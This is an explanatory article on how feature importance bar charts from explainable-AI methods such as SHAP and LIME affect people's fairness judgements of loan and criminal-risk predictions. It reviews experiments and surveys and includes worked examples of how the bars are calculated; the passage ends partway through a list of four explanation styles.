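# Do feature importance bar charts change how people judge the fairness of credit and criminal-risk predictions?

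## What the charts show and what people are asked to judge

A feature importance bar chart shows how much each piece of information about a person contributed to a computer model's prediction. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and some courts in the United States use them to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Many of the models are too complicated for people to understand directly. They also learn from past records, so they can repeat past discrimination. The charts come from explainable AI, a field that tries to show how such models work. Part of its promise is fairness, because a person who can see that an applicant's sex counted against her can object to the prediction or overrule it.

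Whether the charts work as intended depends on the people who read them, so researchers test them in experiments. Participants see a prediction, with or without a chart, and say how fair they think it is.

### One applicant and one chart

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge applications for small loans. One profile described an employed teacher's aide from Nevada who had attended Harvey Mudd College and wanted $4,799 to consolidate debts. A figure beside each entry showed how the applicant compared with others in the data. For example, 73% of them were also employed, and fewer than 1% were teacher's aides. The AI's prediction that this person would repay late appeared below the profile. The participant then chose an answer on a five-point scale from "Definitely Late" to "Definitely Complete",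 where "complete" meant repaying on time.

Some participants saw only a profile and a prediction of this kind. Others also saw a chart with one horizontal bar for each line of the profile. Blue bars showed what pushed the prediction towards "Complete", red bars showed what pushed it towards "Late", and a longer bar meant a stronger effect. Suppose the teacher's aide had a short blue bar beside "Employed" and a long red one beside "Nevada". A reader would gather that having a job helped a little and that living in Nevada hurt much more.

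Each line of the profile is a feature, a piece of information that the model uses. The number behind each bar is a feature attribution, the size and direction of that feature's contribution to the prediction. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods for calculating attributions. The meaning of the colours varies between charts. In the chart just described, red marks a feature that counts against the applicant, but in the SHAP charts that participants saw in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), red marks a feature that raises the prediction.

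The teacher's aide's chart would be a local explanation, because it concerns one person's prediction. With local charts, readers have to work out how the model generally behaves from a handful of individual cases. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, so it is the same for every applicant. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), a study of reoffending predictions, used a global explanation that showed a row of plus or minus signs beside each feature, with more signs for a heavier weight. This closely resembles a bar chart, with typed characters in place of bars.

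### Sex, race and the features that stand in for them

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. US law, for example, forbids lenders to consider gender in loan decisions. Leaving a protected attribute out of the model is usually called *fairness through unawareness*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the standard reason why this approach fails, which is that the remaining features also encode the missing attribute. An unprotected feature that correlates with a protected attribute is called a proxy. A first name can reveal gender, and so can a combination of harmless-looking details, such as a person's browsing history.

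A model can be biased directly, through the protected attribute itself, or indirectly, through a proxy. Goyal and colleagues built one model of each kind. Some of their participants saw profiles that listed gender, while others saw profiles that listed university instead, and several of the universities were women's colleges. A red bar beside the name of a women's college shows the same sort of effect on the prediction as a red bar beside "Female", but the bias is harder to recognize because the reader has to know that it is a women's college and see why that matters.

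Bias in this sense concerns groups, and researchers need a way to measure it. The measure that Goyal and colleagues chose is demographic parity, the condition that different groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate. Their participants saw ten applicants in the first round, five women and five men. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, which gives rates of 40% and 60%:

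parity ratio = women's rate ÷ men's rate = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. US hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this model fails that test. There are so few applicants that one more favourable prediction for a woman would have brought the ratio to exactly 1. No local chart shows this ratio. To notice the disparity, a participant would have to tally predictions across applicants, or see a bar for gender and guess that the rates differ.

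Demographic parity also doesn't take into account who repays. It is one of many fairness criteria. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 empirical studies, points to more than twenty formal definitions of fairness, some of which no model can satisfy together. A claim that a model is "in fact" unfair therefore always means that it is unfair by some stated criterion.

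### Five different judgements

Perceived fairness is how fair a person says something is, and it may differ from every statistical measure of fairness. What people are asked to judge varies between studies, and the table gives one example of each main kind of judgement. The two examples from 2021 come from *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021), a small pilot in which people read about a refused home loan. They saw a written list of features, ranked by importance in some versions, but no bar chart.

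| What people judge | Example of the wording | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a feature may be used | "Considering race as a factor in criminal risk prediction", rated between pairs such as unethical and ethical | Dodge and colleagues, crime |
| Whether one person's treatment was fair | "Overall, the applying individual is treated fairly" | Schoeffer and colleagues, 2021, credit |
| Whether the process was fair | "How the software made the prediction was fair" | Dodge and colleagues, crime |
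| Whether there was enough information | "I received sufficient information to judge" the procedures | Schoeffer and colleagues, 2021, credit |
| Whether the model is biased | "The AI system was fair across different genders" | Goyal and colleagues, credit |

People can judge a feature from a list of the model's inputs, without a chart. Starke and colleagues describe research in which people weighed, among other things, whether a feature was relevant, whether it was reliable and whether the person being assessed had any choice about it. A chart mainly adds the length of each bar to that list. The length makes no difference to someone who rules out race on principle, because they will object to a short bar as much as to a long one.

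In theory, a fair decision is distinct from a fair process, because someone can think a refusal correct and still dislike how the model reached it. Questionnaires separate the two less clearly. In the 2021 pilot, the statement about the applicant's treatment is one of five items on *procedural* fairness. Dodge and colleagues ask about the process after each individual defendant, so the answer probably reflects the case as well. Starke and colleagues note that some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" more narrowly, for the choice of input features alone.

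Informational fairness is further from the everyday meaning of fairness. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, call a system informationally fair if it adequately explains its process and outcomes, and they deliberately did not ask whether those outcomes or procedures were themselves fair. A person could therefore give a lender a high rating for clearly explaining that it scores women lower. In the 2021 pilot, which had 58 participants, scores for procedural and informational fairness correlated at only 0.47, so each accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

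Perceived bias, meaning how far a person believes that a model discriminates or uses features it should not, is also hard to measure. Kaufman and colleagues added up answers to four yes-or-no questions: whether the model includes potentially discriminating factors, whether it uses every feature it should, whether it avoids unnecessary ones, and whether it is fair. Their loan model used an applicant's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, but not debts or past repayments. A participant who reasonably objected to that gap would have raised the bias score without suspecting any discrimination.

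For these reasons the answers cannot be combined into one average. If a chart shows a long bar for gender, the same reader may feel better informed and also think worse of the process. One score would then rise while the other fell, and a pooled figure could show no effect. Converting the scores to a common unit would not solve this, although the units do differ. Dodge and colleagues used a seven-point scale for each case, Goyal and colleagues a five-point scale after ten applicants, and Kaufman and colleagues a total over seven scenarios. Starke and colleagues found no validated scale for the perceived fairness of algorithms. Seven of the studies in their review relied on a single question, and sixteen adapted existing fairness scales.

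A chart that lowers fairness ratings improves people's judgment only when the model is unfair. In a study that tested only biased models, a chart that made people suspicious of every model would appear to work. Dodge and colleagues guarded against this by training one model on the original records and another on records they had altered to reduce racial bias. The alteration cut the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. A useful explanation should widen the gap between the two models' fairness ratings. The 2021 pilot has no such check. It reports that its model was about 80% accurate but not whether the model treated men and women alike, so readers can't tell whether a high or a low fairness rating was correct.

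### The records behind the predictions

Most of the crime studies start from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, covering two years. The defendants were scored by COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica made the records famous by reporting that the program often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and was about 64% accurate.

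Participants do not usually judge COMPAS itself. Dodge and colleagues trained a simple model on five features: race, age, seriousness of the charge, number of prior convictions and any juvenile convictions. It was right 67% of the time. Changing only the defendant's race would have flipped its prediction in 23 test cases and left it the same in 992. Each participant saw six cases, including two whose prediction depended on race in this way, because the researchers wanted enough of them to compare. Participants therefore saw race-dependent predictions far more often than the model produced them.

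Credit studies use more varied data sources. Goyal and colleagues used records of about 14,000 loans from Prosper, a US website for personal loans. Borrowers had either repaid these loans or fallen behind on them. The records contained no gender, so the researchers assigned one to each borrower so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They then generated universities to match the assigned genders. The bias was therefore entirely artificial, and its size was known. Researchers also use loan records released by Lending Club, another US online lender. The 2021 pilot used home-loan data from a public competition website, which includes gender, but only 480 applications were complete enough to use.

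Kaufman and colleagues used census records of 48,842 people as a stand-in for loan data. The records include incomes but no lending decisions, so the researchers turned a prediction about income into a recommendation to lend. Under this rule, 31% of men and 11% of women would receive a loan, a parity ratio of about 0.35. This gap is much wider than in the Prosper experiment, and it reflects differences in income rather than repayment. Sex was also explicitly one of the features, which a US lender could not allow. The results show how people react to blatant direct bias, but they may be less relevant to the kind of bias a real applicant is likely to meet.

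### Who answers the questions

The participants are usually recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, websites that pay people to complete short tasks. Dodge and colleagues had 160 participants, Goyal and colleagues 350, and Kaufman and colleagues 818 across eleven surveys. Most are not loan officers or judges, and none stands to lose a loan or go to jail because of the predictions they judge.

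Studies in the wider field follow similar practices. In *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023) examined 283 studies from two leading conferences and found that online workers were the largest single group of participants, in 86 studies. Most participants were in the United States, and a typical study involved each participant only once. Earlier research cited in the paper found that Mechanical Turk workers were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. Studies reviewed by Starke and colleagues found that conservatives tend to accept race and gender as features more readily than liberals do, so a liberal sample may overstate how strongly the public would react to a bar for race.

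In a between-subjects design, different people see different versions, such as a profile with a chart and a profile without one, and the researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees more than one version, and the researchers compare that person's answers. Goyal and colleagues used both. Separate groups worked with and without charts, and everyone then learned that the model was biased and judged ten more applicants. Comparing each person's answers before and after learning of the bias requires fewer people, but by the second phase a survey had already asked participants whether the system was fair across genders, so some of the change in their answers may come from having heard the question.

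## How the bars are calculated and what they leave out

Two charts can explain the same prediction by the same model and still have bars of different lengths, because there are several ways to calculate a bar. A small invented example makes the differences easier to follow. A lender gives each applicant a score with this formula:

score = 0.20 + 0.04 × income + 0.10 if the applicant is male

Income is in units of $10,000, and a higher score improves the chance of a loan. The average income is 5, or $50,000, and half of the applicants are men. A woman who earns $40,000 scores 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36. A man with the same income scores 0.46, so the model is directly biased against women.

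### Bars from the model's own weights

The simplest chart plots the weights in the formula, with bars of 0.04 for income and 0.10 for being male. This is a global explanation, and the plus and minus signs in the reoffending study by Dodge and colleagues represent such weights. The bars' lengths are hard to compare because they depend on the units. If the lender recorded income in thousands of dollars, the weight would fall to 0.004 and the bar would be a tenth as long, but every applicant's score would stay the same.

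A local chart could show each weight multiplied by the applicant's own value. The woman's chart would then have a bar of 0.16 for income and no bar for sex, because the formula adds nothing for women. The lender could also write the same model as 0.30 + 0.04 × income, minus 0.10 if the applicant is female. Every score would stay the same, but her chart would show −0.10 for sex, because the rewritten formula uses a man rather than a woman as the starting point.

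Any local chart of this kind needs a point of comparison like this. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the methods in use and conclude that all of them make assumptions. LIME and SHAP, the two methods the experiments mostly use, make different assumptions.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any model without looking inside it. The method only needs to feed cases to the model and record the predictions. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out how the standard software does this for data in tables, such as loan records:

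1. It divides each numerical feature into four bands, with about a quarter of the applicants in each.
2. It generates thousands of altered applicants. For each feature it picks a band at random and then a value within that band.
3. It obtains the model's prediction for each altered applicant, and gives more weight to those who share more bands with the real one.
4. It fits a simple linear formula to these predictions. Each feature in the formula has only two states: in the same band as the real applicant, or not. The weights in this formula become the bars.

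A LIME bar therefore describes a range of values, such as "income between $37,000 and $50,000". Suppose the average incomes in the lender's four bands are 2.5, 4.4, 5.6 and 7.5, and the woman is in the 4.4 band. The other three bands average 5.2, so her income bar is 0.04 × (4.4 − 5.2) = −0.032. Everyone else in her band gets the same bar. If a small raise moved her into the next band, the bar would change to +0.032. For sex, the altered applicants are either women or men, so the bar compares her with men and is −0.10.

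Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model like this one, the bars are proportional to the model's weights, and a feature that the model ignores gets a bar of zero, apart from some noise due to random sampling. But for models that split the data into regions, as decision trees do, LIME can produce artefacts that may mislead the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if a model is very non-linear even close to the applicant, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully.

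### SHAP

SHAP borrows from game theory, where Shapley values are a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. What they divide is the gap between one person's prediction and the average prediction, which they call the base value:

prediction = base value + sum of the attributions

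SHAP starts from the base value, which is the expected prediction when none of an applicant's features are known. It then adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. These changes can depend on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

Suppose another lender adds 0.20 to the score only if an applicant has a job and no late payments. Half of the applicants meet each condition, independently, so the average bonus is 0.05. For an applicant who meets both, revealing the job first raises the expected bonus from 0.05 to 0.10, and revealing the payment record then raises it to 0.20. The job gets 0.05 and the payment record gets 0.10. In the opposite order these numbers swap, so each feature's bar is the average, 0.075. Two features have only two possible orders, but five have 120 and ten have more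 than three million, so the software usually relies on shortcuts or estimates.

For a linear model whose features are treated as independent, the order makes no difference and the calculation is short:

attribution = weight × (value − average value)

In the original example the base value is 0.20 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.45. The average for "male" is 0.5 because half of the applicants are men. The woman's bars are:

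income: 0.04 × (4 − 5) = −0.04

sex: 0.10 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05

They add up correctly, since 0.45 − 0.04 − 0.05 = 0.36. Rewriting the formula with women counted as 1 would not change either bar. The table compares the three local charts of this prediction.

| Method | Income bar | Sex bar | What the bars compare her with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × value | +0.16 | 0 | No income, and a woman |
| LIME | −0.032 | −0.10 | Other income bands, and men |
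| SHAP | −0.04 | −0.05 | The average applicant |

Sex matters slightly more than income in the SHAP chart and three times as much as income in the LIME chart. All the numbers are correct, but the two methods measure slightly different things, and a participant who sees only one chart has no way to know this. LIME's bars also may not add up exactly to the prediction. Here they lead to 0.376 instead of 0.36 because LIME uses the woman's income band rather than her exact income.

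Such disagreement is common with real models. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks. When two methods ranked the features for the same prediction, the correlation between their rankings was typically below 0.5. An experiment that uses SHAP charts therefore tests only SHAP charts, and another method might have shown the same participants different features.

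The scale can also mislead, because bars of equal length can represent very different changes in someone's chances. Many classifiers produce log-odds, a transformed probability with no upper or lower limit, and SHAP calculates the bars in those units. On this scale, a bar of −1 lowers a probability of 50% to 27%, but it lowers a probability of 5% only to 2%. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, show a chart for a person whose predicted log-odds of earning more than $50,000 are −6.75, a probability of about 0.1%. The longest bar in that chart is for capital gains, of which the person had none, so a feature can contribute the most to a prediction even when its value is zero.

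The bars also don't show the lender's cutoff for approval. If the lender approved everyone who scored at least 0.40, the woman would be refused and a man with the same income would be approved. If the cutoff were 0.30, both would be approved, but her bars would be the same.

### Removing sex from the model

Suppose the lender now deletes sex from the model and refits it by least squares to the same records. Men in these records have an average income of 6 and women an average of 4, and the variance of income over all applicants is 4. Income is therefore a proxy for sex, though a weak one. The covariance between being male and income is 0.5 × 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 0.5, and the new weight on income is:

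0.04 + 0.10 × (0.5 ÷ 4) = 0.0525

The additional 0.0125 is the part of the old advantage for men that income can reproduce. The refitted formula, 0.1875 + 0.0525 × income, now gives the woman and a man with her income the same score, 0.3975. Her chart has a single bar, −0.0525 for income.

The new model has no direct bias, so the bar that showed it is gone. But the average gap between men and women is still 0.0525 × 2 = 0.105, compared with 0.04 × 2 + 0.10 = 0.18 in the original model. Of the remaining gap, 0.08 comes from the weight that income already had, and 0.025 comes from income standing in for sex. The chart combines the two in a single income bar, with a label that doesn't mention sex. Whether people connect that bar with sex is a question for the experiments.

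### How correlated features share credit

The simple SHAP formula treats income and sex as independent, but they are correlated in this example. The two ways to handle this correlation can produce different charts for the same model.

When SHAP reveals the applicant's sex before her income, it has to fill in values for the income. *Interventional* SHAP draws them from all applicants, men included. The refitted model does not use sex, so revealing it changes nothing and the sex bar is zero. *Observational* SHAP draws the values from women only. Their average income is 4, so revealing her sex lowers the expected score from 0.45 to 0.3975, and revealing her income then changes nothing further. If income is revealed first, it accounts for the whole drop and sex for none of it. Averaging the two orders gives each feature a bar of about −0.026, so the chart shows a bar for sex even though the model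 does not use it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version has its uses. They trained a model on Lending Club loans to predict default, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of SHAP value. They then replaced up to ten of the top features, one at a time, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, because the observational one included features that the model barely used or ignored. They recommend the interventional version for applicants who want to know what to change. They also note that the observational version can help to expose a model that depends implicitly on a sensitive feature its makers have left out. An interventional chart, which researchers would normally want for explaining the model itself, does not show this dependence.

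Interventional SHAP has its own weakness because it tests the model on combinations of feature values that may not exist. Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), in *FINCH*, give an example from bicycle rentals, where changing the month without the season produces a July in winter. In loan data, the equivalent might be a 22-year-old with thirty years of work experience. The model's prediction for such a person is little evidence of how it treats real applicants, but it still affects the bars.

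Importance can also be divided between features when the model is fitted, before anyone draws a chart. If two features carry nearly the same information, some fitting procedures put all the weight on one of them and others spread it over both. The resulting models may be equally accurate, but one would produce a single long bar and the other two short ones. SHAP's *bar plot*, a guide to the charting software, shows this kind of overlap between marital status and relationship in the census income data that researchers often use in place of loan records. The relationship feature records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so it also reveals sex. Kleinau and colleagues warn that the combined influence of correlated features may appear in one bar or be spread over several, and that the chart does not show which has happened.

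### Influence is not unfairness

A bar measures how much a feature moved a prediction. It doesn't show whether the feature should have moved it, though sometimes the answer is obvious. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The model was 94% accurate, but the chart for one message showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

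A long bar for income is much harder to judge. SHAP's tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* shows why, using simulated data on 10,000 credit applicants with four features: job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Women and men in the simulation are equally likely to default. When the records understate women's incomes, the model predicts a higher risk for women, and the SHAP breakdown attributes the difference to reported income. But it would also attribute the difference to income if women actually earned less. The lender should correct its records if they are wrong, but if the incomes are accurate, it faces a dispute about what fairness requires. According to the tutorial, SHAP values alone can't distinguish the two cases.

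Errors in the recorded outcomes are even harder to trace. In another run of the simulation, some of the women's defaults go unrecorded. This causes no noticeable gap at first, because none of the four features is correlated with sex. The tutorial then adds a score for purchases from an invented "brand X", which women tend to buy more. A gap opens in women's favour, and the brand X bar accounts for it even though the purchase data are correct. When sex is added to the model too, the whole effect moves from the brand X bar to the sex bar. A bar therefore shows which feature brings a bias into the prediction, but the error behind it may be in other data, as with the default records here.

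Using sex as a feature can even make a model more accurate. Suppose the first lender's formula contained no advantage for men, but its records understated every woman's income by $10,000. Adding 0.04 to each woman's score would cancel the error exactly. Each woman's chart would then show a bar for sex. A reader who rejects any use of sex would object to that bar, but one who wants people with equal incomes to be treated equally might not.

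Averaged over many people, the bars show how much each feature contributes to the gap in average scores between groups, which is one statistical measure of fairness. In the lender's original model, every woman has a sex bar of −0.05 and every man one of +0.05, a difference of 0.10. The income bars average −0.04 for women and +0.04 for men, a difference of 0.08. Together, these differences make up the 0.18 gap in average scores. The SHAP tutorial splits its gaps the same way, and in one simulation it finds two biases that cancel out, so men and women have similar average scores while individual women still lose. Equal average scores also don't guarantee that equal proportions of men and women get loans. Measures that depend on who repays need information that the bars don't contain.

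Sarpong and Commey also caution against reading the bars as cause and effect. The income bar describes how the model's output responds to the income on record. It does not show that a higher income would make this woman more likely to repay, and someone who reads it that way may think the model is fairer than the evidence warrants.

### Longest bar first

Charts conventionally list features in order of absolute size, so a bar of −0.05 comes above a bar of +0.04. SHAP's charting software does this unless the user chooses another order, and it draws at most ten bars by default. In a *waterfall plot*, where each bar begins where the previous one ended, SHAP groups the smallest features together at the bottom. With these defaults, a protected attribute ranked twelfth would not have its own bar.

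The order of the bars shows only how a feature compares with the others. In the woman's SHAP chart, sex comes first. For another woman, with an income of 2, the income bar grows to −0.12 and sex drops to second place, although it lowers her prediction by the same amount. Someone who looked mainly at the top of each chart could conclude that the model treats the two women's sex differently. Experiments are needed to establish whether position affects readers in this way.

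Global charts don't show the direction of a feature's effect. A feature's positive and negative SHAP values cancel out across all applicants, so the software averages their absolute values. In the example, sex gets a global bar of 0.05. The bar shows that sex affects the predictions, but it would look the same if the model favoured women.

### How the records describe age and race

Before training a model, its developers decide how to record each feature. They might enter age in years or in ten-year bands, and race in four categories or two. These choices can move a protected attribute up or down the chart.

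Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how far SHAP values change with feature representation, using two sets of 2018 US census data from Virginia. One covers 46,144 people and eight features, and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The other covers 25,524 people and sixteen features, and is used to predict whether a person has public health insurance. Neither task concerns loans or crime, and no participants looked at the charts.

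In the income data, grouping ages into bands moved age by up to 20 places in some people's rankings. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. For one person, age had the longest bar, at 0.99. After the researchers sorted ages into twelve bands of equal width and used the median age in each band, the bar shrank to 0.37 and fell to fifth place.

This happens because SHAP compares each case with typical ones. Hwang and colleagues describe an imaginary loan applicant, Ann, who is 30 in a data set where most people are older. Her age is unusual, so it gets a long bar. If her age is recorded only as under 50, she resembles most other applicants and the bar shrinks. The same happened to a real 22-year-old in the insurance data, whose age bar became negligible when age was given as a range.

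The importance of race also depended on how the researchers grouped people. They began with four categories: White, Black, Asian and other. Merging the White category with either the Black or the Asian category could bring the importance of race close to zero. Using just two categories, one group and everyone else, also lowered the average importance of race, whichever group they chose.

Some of these changes reflect real changes in the model. In their main sensitivity tests, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model after every regrouping. A model that has only broad age bands can't rely on exact age, so a shorter bar in these tests accurately describes a different model. The drop in one person's age bar from 0.99 to 0.37 is more troubling, because the researchers kept the same model and changed only the description of age used to produce the explanation.

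Splitting a feature has a similar effect. Software often turns one category into several yes-or-no features, such as "race is White" and "race is Black", each with its own bar. Hwang and colleagues add these bars together before ranking race, but ordinary charts may show them separately. The lender could write its original formula as 0.25 + 0.04 × income + 0.05 if male − 0.05 if female, which gives every applicant the same score as before. The woman's SHAP chart would then have two bars for sex, each −0.025, both below income.

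People can also make attributions misleading on purpose. But even when developers are honest, a participant's impression of how much race or age counts may depend on how those attributes were recorded long before the experiment. Sarpong and Commey propose that studies using attributions report the assumptions behind them. Fairness experiments would have to include how the researchers recorded protected attributes, since a short bar for race could mean either that the model hardly uses race or that the categories hide how much it does.

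## Fairness ratings of criminal-risk predictions

People have opinions about what a court should take into account before they see a feature importance bar chart. Researchers have measured these opinions by asking about features on their own, and the answers help account for people's reactions to explanations.

### Which features people accept

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, the commercial program that produced the risk scores in the Broward County records. Mechanical Turk workers made up 196 of the participants, and a survey company recruited the other 380 to resemble the US population. Participants read that judges in Broward County were using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. They then rated, on a seven-point scale,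 how far they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information that the program takes into account. Each kind came with a sample question, such as "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" Participants were not shown any defendants, predictions or charts.

The table shows the answers from the Mechanical Turk workers. The other sample ranked the features similarly but agreed less.

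| Feature | Average rating (1–7) | Called it fair | Called it unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 95% | 3% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 6.37 | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of employment and living situation | 4.49 | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 3.87 | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | 3.63 | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 3.14 | 30% | 64% |
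| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 26% | 67% |
| Quality of social life and free time | 2.70 | 23% | 70% |
| Education and school behaviour | 2.70 | 21% | 71% |

Most participants thought five of the ten features were unfair to use, although the list did not include race or sex. A chart could therefore lead people to complain about fairness even if it showed no protected attributes. People have few chances to make such complaints in the experiments with explanations, because the models in those experiments rely mostly on the current charge and the criminal record, which almost everyone accepts. A model that used the whole COMPAS questionnaire might get lower fairness ratings.

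### Eight properties behind the judgements

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also wanted to know why people accept some features and reject others. They proposed eight properties that might matter:

1. **Reliability:** whether a court can assess the feature reliably.
2. **Relevance:** whether it is relevant to the decision.
3. **Privacy:** whether the information is private.
4. **Volitionality:** whether the defendant can change it by making a choice.
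5. **Causing the outcome:** whether it can cause the defendant to breach bail.
6. **Causing a vicious cycle:** whether using it can trap people in crime, for example by jailing people because their friends have been in jail.
7. **Causing disparity:** whether using it can harm groups that the law protects.
8. **Being caused by group membership:** whether belonging to such a group can cause it.

In a pilot survey, people picked reasons for their fairness ratings from this list. They chose relevance in 74% of their answers, and fewer than 3% gave a reason that was not on the list.

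In the main survey, participants rated each feature on all eight properties as well as on fairness. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict from the eight ratings whether a person would call the feature fair. It was right for 88% of the Mechanical Turk workers' judgements and 87% of the other sample's. The analysis counted neutral answers as fair, and on that basis always guessing "fair" would have been right for only 57% of the workers' judgements. Most of the model's mistakes were on ratings near the middle of the scale. It misclassified a third of the neutral ratings but only 1% of the ratings of 7.

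Relevance had by far the strongest association with fairness. Each extra point for relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" answer by 2.47. For someone equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, one more point for relevance would raise the chance of "fair" to 71%, and two more points would raise it to 86%. The next strongest property, causing the outcome, multiplied the odds by only 1.29 per point. The two properties concerning discrimination, causing disparity and being caused by group membership, had no significant association with fairness after controlling for the other properties.

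People may still care about discrimination. The survey left out race and sex, where the concern is most obvious, and participants disagreed more about the two discrimination properties than about any others. More generally, the researchers concluded that people reason from the properties to fairness in much the same way, but disagree about which features have them. For example, two people may agree that a relevant feature is fair to use but disagree about whether a dangerous neighbourhood is relevant to bail.

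The reasoning may also run the other way, with people calling a feature irrelevant because they already dislike its use. In a second pilot survey, people rated the properties without any mention of fairness, and their answers were very similar to those in the main survey. The fairness question itself therefore probably did not distort the property ratings, but people can have a moral opinion about a feature before being asked for it.

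If relevance does drive the judgements, a bar chart could change them. A long bar shows that the model relies heavily on a feature, and a reader might take this as evidence that the feature predicts crime. Using the feature could then seem fairer. But a reader who is sure the feature is irrelevant would probably think worse of a model that relies on it so much.

### Race is different

Few people think a risk model should use race. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 people in the United States which features they would allow as inputs. Criminal history was acceptable to 91.5%, age to 35.5%, sex to 17.5% and race to 6.0%. The participants came from Prolific and all had at least a bachelor's degree, so they don't represent the whole country.

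Before answering this question, participants had compared 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The defendants in each pair had similar criminal records, but a model had labelled one low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants decided whether the difference in labels was fair. One group saw only four facts about the defendants' charges and records. The other three groups also saw each defendant's race, sex or age group. In ten of the pairs, the two defendants differed in all three.

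Participants who saw only the criminal records called the difference in predictions fair in 54.0% of their answers. The figure was 55.9% for those who also saw race, 54.2% for sex and 58.5% for age, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Some participants explained their answers in optional comments. In 11 of the 13 comments that mentioned race, participants called the difference in predictions unfair and said race should not count. In 41 of the 66 comments that mentioned age, however, participants used it to justify the difference, often saying that a younger person was more likely to offend again.

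The absence of an effect for race may seem surprising, since so few people would let a model use it. This may partly be because participants were told each defendant's race but not how much it had affected the prediction, which an explanation could show. Nguyen and colleagues also offered bonuses for judgements that matched common sense, which may also have encouraged conventional answers.

### A plot for each feature

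People may become more willing to accept race as a feature in a prediction model when they see data that link it to reoffending. In *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019) showed 90 Mechanical Turk workers plots of how the chance of reoffending varied with each of eleven features, mostly using the Broward County records. Participants voted on whether to keep each feature in the model or remove it if they thought it was likely to introduce unwanted bias. Thirty worked alone, and the other sixty discussed their votes in groups of three in an online chat.

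Each of these plots shows how reoffending relates to one feature, without accounting for the others. If one racial group in the records was younger on average, for example, the plot for race would include some of the effect of age. A feature importance chart instead shows what affected a model's prediction. If the model also used age, the bar for race could be much shorter than the plot suggested.

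Participants wanted to keep the number of prior charges (93.3% of votes) and age (86.7%). A majority of people in the group discussions voted to remove race, but at least half of those working alone voted to keep it. One participant wrote, "I really hate to include this one, but the chart doesn't lie."

The researchers had invented two of the eleven features, dominant hand and height, and showed participants plots in which left-handed and taller defendants clearly tended to reoffend more. Most participants rejected both features, and only 13.3% of votes were for keeping dominant hand. Participants therefore weighed the plots against what they already believed about the causes of crime.

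The votes on race among people working alone are far from the 6.0% that Nguyen and colleagues found, but the difference may not be due to the plots, because the two studies also recruited different people and asked different questions. Van Berkel and colleagues had no group that voted without plots, although some of them later compared plots with written summaries.

The discussions also showed that these opinions can change quickly, so a rating that someone gives after a few seconds alone with a chart may not be a settled view. When a group disagreed, its members talked and then voted again, and 21.6% of these second votes differed from the same person's first. In one group, a participant argued that race does not inherently make anyone more likely to reoffend and that the data were not very convincing. Another member, who had voted to keep race, then changed their vote.

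### Four ways to explain a prediction

Dodge and colleagues asked people to judge the fairness of actual predictions, with explanations that could reveal the role of race. Some of the predictions came from a model trained on the original Broward County records, and others came from a model trained on records altered to reduce racial bias. Changing only the defendant's race would have flipped some of the predictions.

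The researchers wrote the explanations in four styles, which they took from Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*:

- **Input influence** listed the features with rows of plus or minus signs to show their weights in the model.
- **Demographic-based** explanations gave the share of people in the training records who had reoffended, for each category the defendant belonged to, such as an age group.
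- **Case-based** explanations described what had happened to similar people in the training records.
- **Sensitivity-based** explanations stated what would have had to be different about the defendant for the prediction to change.

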